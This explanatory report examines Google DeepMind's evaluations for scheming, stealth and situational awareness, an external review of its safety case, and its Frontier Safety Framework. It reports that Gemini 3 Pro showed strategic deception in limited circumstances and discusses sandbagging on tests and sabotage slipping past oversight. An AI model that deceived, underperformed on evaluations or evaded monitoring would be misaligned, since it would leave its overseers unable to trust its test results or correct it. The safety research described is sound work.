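In May 2025, Phuong and eight colleagues published a more explicit argument from failed tests, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend, and it covers use of the model inside the company. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

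1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the most skilled people.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The tests measured whether a model could pursue an objective without arousing suspicion and whether it could understand and use its own situation. *Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved two of five stealth challenges and two of 11 situational awareness challenges.

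This argument is considerably better than the reasoning available in 2024. It is based on specific abilities that the threat requires, so critics can examine the link that Phuong had called very rough. It does not depend on knowing the model's goals, and it holds if the model lacks either ability. DeepMind also limited it to immediate successors within four months. However, the two sets of tests are not fully independent safeguards, because weak elicitation or sandbagging could lower both scores at once.

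DeepMind has continued to use this reasoning. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. DeepMind nevertheless judged severe harm very unlikely because the model lacked sufficient stealth and situational awareness. It had solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 situational awareness challenges. Given the evidence of deception, this judgment depended almost entirely on the model's inability to cause such harm.

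### An external review of the safety case

For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues spent about four person-months examining this argument with methods from safety engineering. They praised its clear central claim, the thoughtful tests and the decision to make the tests public. They also found DeepMind's paper more open about its possible weaknesses than most public justifications for releasing advanced models.

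One of the reviewers' main complaints was that the safety case never defines "severe harm". A separate DeepMind paper excludes an ordinary self-driving car crash and includes the permanent destruction of humanity, but leaves society to judge everything in between. The reviewers had to choose their own standard: losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. This is far lower than the tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that Shevlane and colleagues, including Phuong, had used to illustrate extreme harm in 2023. A model might well be able to cause harm on the smaller scale but not the larger one.

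They also found little support for the first premise. The safety case offers "threat modelling and examples" as evidence that people under normal workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat modelling or worked examples, only a short paragraph arguing that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company. They regard this as an intuitive analogy. They say the sources cited on situational awareness show that it comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that a basic level is the right minimum.

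The reviewers offer two accidents as counterexamples, neither of which required any skill at concealment. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost over $460 million. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion standard, so only the CrowdStrike case clearly meets it.

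How much these accidents matter depends on which claim DeepMind is defending. The text of the safety case is mostly about severe harm through scheming, but its diagram contains the broader claim that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Barrett and colleagues think DeepMind chose the broader wording intentionally, because it assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike accident is a direct counterexample to that assumption, at least by the reviewers' definition of severe harm.

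Accidents are weaker evidence of what someone could do deliberately. Companies make huge numbers of software changes, and one disastrous mistake does not mean that someone could reliably cause a disaster on purpose. A person who makes an honest mistake also has no intentions to hide. Still, checks that miss a harmful mistake may also miss a deliberate act with the same effect, in which case sabotage could require much less stealth than the most skilled people have. To defend its premise, DeepMind would need evidence of how often its oversight catches deliberate sabotage, which the analogy with employees does not provide.

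The reviewers found the second premise somewhat better supported. They judged that the results moderately support the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but are only weak evidence that the model would lack them in real use, where it might have other tools, a longer memory and more context. They also pointed out that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, and that developers have commercial reasons to improve situational awareness because it makes models more useful.

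The reviewers held the safety case to a demanding standard. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, and they applied the rigour they would expect for a high-stakes deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make such a decision. They attribute the shortcomings to the state of the field rather than to DeepMind in particular.

Phuong clarified the intended central claim before the review began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft, but it does not appear to have published a reply. Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework, released six days before the date on the review, cites the safety case and gives stealth and situational awareness a formal role. If DeepMind cannot rule out that a model has enough of both to significantly undermine human control, it will periodically assess the risk, including from high-risk internal uses.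 The framework's new glossary does not define "severe".

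## What DeepMind disclosed and how test results bear on decisions

DeepMind described its 2024 tests in unusual detail, which allowed outsiders to find specific faults in them. Commentators welcomed this openness at the time, and again when the company released code for some of the tests. Barrett and colleagues, who reviewed the 2025 safety case, also say DeepMind's openness made their analysis possible, and think all leading developers should be as open.

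### Reuse of the tests

The UK government's Inspect Evals collection reproduces DeepMind's 2024 hacking and self-proliferation tests and includes the 11 self-reasoning tasks from the 2025 follow-up paper. Anyone can run these tests on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

This reuse has revealed errors. In May 2026, the maintainers corrected a challenge that asked for the hash of an administrator's password, a scrambled form in which databases often store passwords, when the right answer was the password itself. An agent that followed the instructions literally could have failed for reasons unrelated to its hacking ability. The mistake may have come from the adapted version rather than from DeepMind. For about ten days that spring, another error made the limit on an agent's messages, 50 by default, act as a limit on the number of answers it could submit. Scores on shared tests are therefore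 comparable only if people use the same version.

The self-proliferation tests are more work to run. By default a person has to approve every action, because the agent has open access to the web and could send spam or download something malicious. The maintainers of Inspect Evals removed the expert best-of-N versions, which they say were broken. An outsider can still repeat the full tasks and the milestones, but would have to repair the old code to measure expert help in bits.

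In his 2024 post on dangerous-capability evaluations, Stein-Perlman argued that publishing tests lets outsiders judge their quality and suggest improvements, and lets other companies use them. If a developer gives enough detail, he added, others can also run the tests and compare their scores with the developer's. He recommended DeepMind's hacking and self-reasoning tests in particular to other companies.

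Publishing tests also has drawbacks. Some tests, especially those on biological and chemical weapons, contain dangerous information. Later models can also be trained on published solutions and then pass from memory, which Palisade suspected had happened in some of its hacking tests. As a compromise, Stein-Perlman proposed sharing sensitive tests privately with governments, other developers and selected evaluators, and publishing a small, partly random sample with transcripts.

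As its own precaution against leaks, Inspect Evals leaves the answers to the hacking challenges out of the public code and keeps the self-proliferation solutions in an encrypted file. The password is in the public instructions, so the encryption mainly protects against software that collects training data automatically.

### How DeepMind compared with other companies

In the same post, Stein-Perlman compared how AI companies tested for dangerous capabilities. He ranked DeepMind first, slightly ahead of OpenAI and Anthropic, with Meta far behind and everyone else further back. DeepMind covered the range of threats best and was the most open about its methods and results. But all three leading companies did poorly at giving outside evaluators access to models before release, and DeepMind was the worst of them.

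He endorsed the ranking only weakly and called his review shallow. The review relied on the companies' own reports and did not examine individual tasks, so it is better evidence of how much the companies disclosed than of how good their tests were. DeepMind could therefore rank first even if Greenblatt's criticism of the code-security tests is correct.

### Disclosure for later Gemini models

DeepMind's reputation for openness suffered in the spring of 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a short document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety results. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the card was still missing. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had promised to publish its models' capabilities and limitations and to be open about its risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that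 more safety information was "forthcoming".

Google's head of product for Gemini gave a different explanation on 3 April, telling TechCrunch that there was no card because the company considered the release experimental. This comes from a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development. Google published the card on 16 April, about three weeks after the release. According to PauseAI, the card did not mention external testing. Google added a reference to outside testers on 28 April but did not name them.

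The "experimental" label was a poor reason for the delay. A later edition of the card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview*, explains in a footnote that the model previously called "Preview" was the experimental version from March, so the model Google documented in April was the one it had already released. If Google had tested it before release, as the spokesperson said, the failure was in disclosure rather than testing, but outsiders could not verify that during those three weeks.

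Google has since published its safety information in several kinds of document. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) describes model cards as providing essential information and refers readers to technical reports for more detail. In November 2025, Google also published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's results under the Frontier Safety Framework. The following month, Google DeepMind (2025) named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside groups that had tested Gemini 3, a kind of detail that had been missing in April.

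Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report for Gemini 4 Argon is more than 90 pages long. It has separate sections on independent outside testing for weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation, and one on whether the model recognised the weapons tests and deliberately underperformed. Google initially provided far less for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The new report partly answers Stein-Perlman's complaint about outside access, though how fully depends on how much time and access the testers had.

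### From scores to protective measures

When the 2024 paper appeared, DeepMind had made no public commitment to act on the results. The team scored the models from 0 to 4 in each area except weapons, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that the team had set no thresholds in advance, and that a model could get full marks on some of the tests and still score well below 4. A rise from 1 to 2 would therefore have indicated that a model was more capable, but would not have required DeepMind to do anything.

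The Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 was meant to provide the missing connection between test results and decisions. It defined critical capability levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. If a model passed an early-warning test set below one of these levels, DeepMind would prepare security against theft of the model and limits on what users could do with it. If a model reached a critical level before these protections were ready, DeepMind would pause development and deployment.

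In her July 2024 talk, Phuong said that DeepMind had "committed" to run tests for all seven threats it was tracking, and to introduce protections once the tests triggered. The framework's own wording was weaker. As Stein-Perlman had noted, the word "commit" did not appear in it, and the planned frequency of testing was only an aim. Phuong also acknowledged that DeepMind still lacked at-threshold tests and clear thresholds for action.

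An audience member asked Phuong how people could agree on where to draw those lines, given that a model with a biology professor's knowledge might be good for everyone to have. She hoped that evaluations would help build consensus by showing what could go wrong. She did not think it was necessarily the companies' job to lead that discussion.

### Criticism of the first framework

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that any framework was far better than none, and liked that DeepMind's applied to all of Google. OpenAI's framework did not cover its partner Microsoft, which had access to all of OpenAI's models. But he agreed with Stein-Perlman that DeepMind's framework was "weak and unambitious".

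One of Mowshowitz's objections was to the gap between rounds of testing. DeepMind's rule called for tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute, compared with fourfold at Anthropic and twofold at OpenAI. A model would have gone through two rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule before its first under DeepMind's. DeepMind also planned to test after every three months of further training, which Mowshowitz welcomed, although he saw no reason to expect dangerous abilities to appear on a schedule. Wide gaps are safe only if abilities grow smoothly, and he did not want to depend on that.

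He also objected that DeepMind had described levels of protection without saying which it would apply at which level of danger. DeepMind itself listed that as future work. This was arguably the most serious gap, since a test can hardly guide a decision if nobody has decided what to do when a model passes it. He also thought some of the critical levels were very high. A model would reach one of the cybersecurity levels only when it could help an amateur carry out a severe attack on critical infrastructure. The early-warning tests were supposed to trigger well before that, but in his view DeepMind had not explained how it would know that a threshold was near.

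Mowshowitz found it strange that the framework left out persuasion, since DeepMind's own evaluations covered it. A reader replied that persuasion should not be a priority for now, because research automation, autonomy, hacking and perhaps weapons were much more likely to enable extreme harm over the next few years. The reader guessed that DeepMind's safety team agreed.

That is a reasonable argument about where to spend effort, and it fits Greenblatt's doubts about whether the persuasion tests measured anything important. But it meant DeepMind was running studies with human volunteers in an area where no result would have required a response under its own framework.

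### What later versions changed

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of the framework:

| Version | Date | Main features or changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | Critical levels in four areas, all concerned with misuse |
| 2.0 | 4 February 2025 | Covers deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals its developers did not intend |
| 3.0 | 22 September 2025 | Includes harmful manipulation; explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable |
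| 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | Adds "tracked" levels in some areas, a governance section and a glossary |

Several of these changes respond to gaps that critics pointed out in 2024. The first framework did not cover models that pursue their own goals. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes the second framework's measures for detecting and monitoring deceptive alignment. Persuasion returned as harmful manipulation. The Argon report's assessment of manipulation against its critical level is about 11 pages long, longer than the equivalent assessment for any other risk.

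Version 3.0 was also more explicit about the final step of the process. Early-warning tests would inform a broader assessment, which would end in a decision about whether the risk was acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). Treating a test score as one piece of evidence among several allows for the weaknesses of individual tests, but it also gives the company more discretion than a fixed threshold would.

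The company still makes that decision itself. According to ConductAtlas' independent summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, an internal governance body must approve a written safety case before a model can be broadly deployed. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 update, describes the update as an improvement overall, but the new governance section as thin and outside accountability as limited.

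Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether the 2025 safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 Pro or was purely research, even after reading it alongside the framework and the model card. The safety case appeared after the model's release, although DeepMind may have had the results earlier. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. They recommend that reviewers ask developers to state explicitly which decision a safety case is meant to support.

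In September 2026, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Capability tests are supposed to inform protective measures like this one, though a company can have safety concerns for reasons other than a test score.

### Whether to rely on commitments and tests before release

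Rohin Shah, who co-authored the 2024 paper and heads DeepMind's work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, thinks the safety community puts too much weight on both commitments and tests before release. He was speaking for himself in an interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, recorded in December 2025.

Shah's first objection to commitments is that researchers change their minds about what is safe. A few years ago, many thought developers should add more alignment research to a model's training data so that the model could help with that research. Now he thinks it is better to filter it out, partly because it could teach a misaligned model how to evade its developers' safeguards. A company that had committed to the earlier idea would be stuck with a bad policy.

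Shah also doubts that commitments bind anyone. Anthropic used strong language in the first version of its safety policy and later weakened it, which he considers an improvement. He similarly defends DeepMind's first framework, which critics faulted for never using the word "commit", because he thinks it gave the public a more accurate idea of what Google would do.

He gives three reasons not to rely on tests before release. First, companies want to release a finished model quickly, so a test that holds up the launch has to be fast, and testers could do better work with more time. Second, he expects capabilities to grow fairly smoothly, so he sees little danger in releasing a model if the previous one, or a version tested a month ago, was below a threshold with a sufficient safety margin. Third, a misaligned model could do more damage inside the company, where it has more permissions, and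 a test just before public release comes too late to prevent that.

Shah makes an exception for a model's tendency to misbehave, which small changes in training can greatly alter. Before every launch, DeepMind checks whether the model will, for example, help write a suicide note or incite violence, and it will hold back a model that does badly enough.

These arguments are more persuasive about when to test than about whether the results should bind the company. Shah's approach still needs thresholds and safety margins, which Phuong asked for in 2024. His point about internal use is a reason to test earlier, before staff give a model wide access. The argument from smooth progress also depends on the ability in question. Overall capability may rise steadily while a particular skill improves sharply, as DeepMind's hacking scores did between Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, partly because of better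 elicitation. New models also now follow each other quickly. Google made Gemini 4 Carbon generally available on 10 November 2026 (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*), less than six weeks after it announced the restrictions on Argon.

People who want binding tests also worry about who makes the final decision. Shah told Wiblin that his team's role is advisory. He can raise a concern with his manager, Anca Dragan, who can recommend against a launch, but if Google's chief executive disagrees, the chief executive's decision stands. Shah considers this a healthy arrangement because his job is to give decision-makers good information. Wiblin pointed out that outsiders may have no particular reason to trust those decision-makers, and that commitments can also help competing companies coordinate. Mowshowitz thinks a framework that a company does not follow is worth nothing. Shah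 largely agrees that what companies do matters more than what they write down, but concludes that they should promise less.

He would instead like outside experts to get enough access to examine a company's practices in detail and publish their findings, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. He agreed with Wiblin's comparison to central banks, whose specialists are in constant contact with the banks they supervise. If such access is not politically feasible, he would like better public scorecards. His favourite is AI Lab Watch, which Stein-Perlman runs.

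Expert audits could catch problems that a fixed rule would miss, such as poor elicitation or a badly designed task. But auditors need access, and Shah was reluctant to have companies commit even to that. He worried that outside evaluators might not protect dangerous information about weapons as well as Google does. Barrett and colleagues never received the engineering documents they would expect to support a safety case. If the company decides how much an auditor sees, an audit has much the same weakness as a voluntary commitment.
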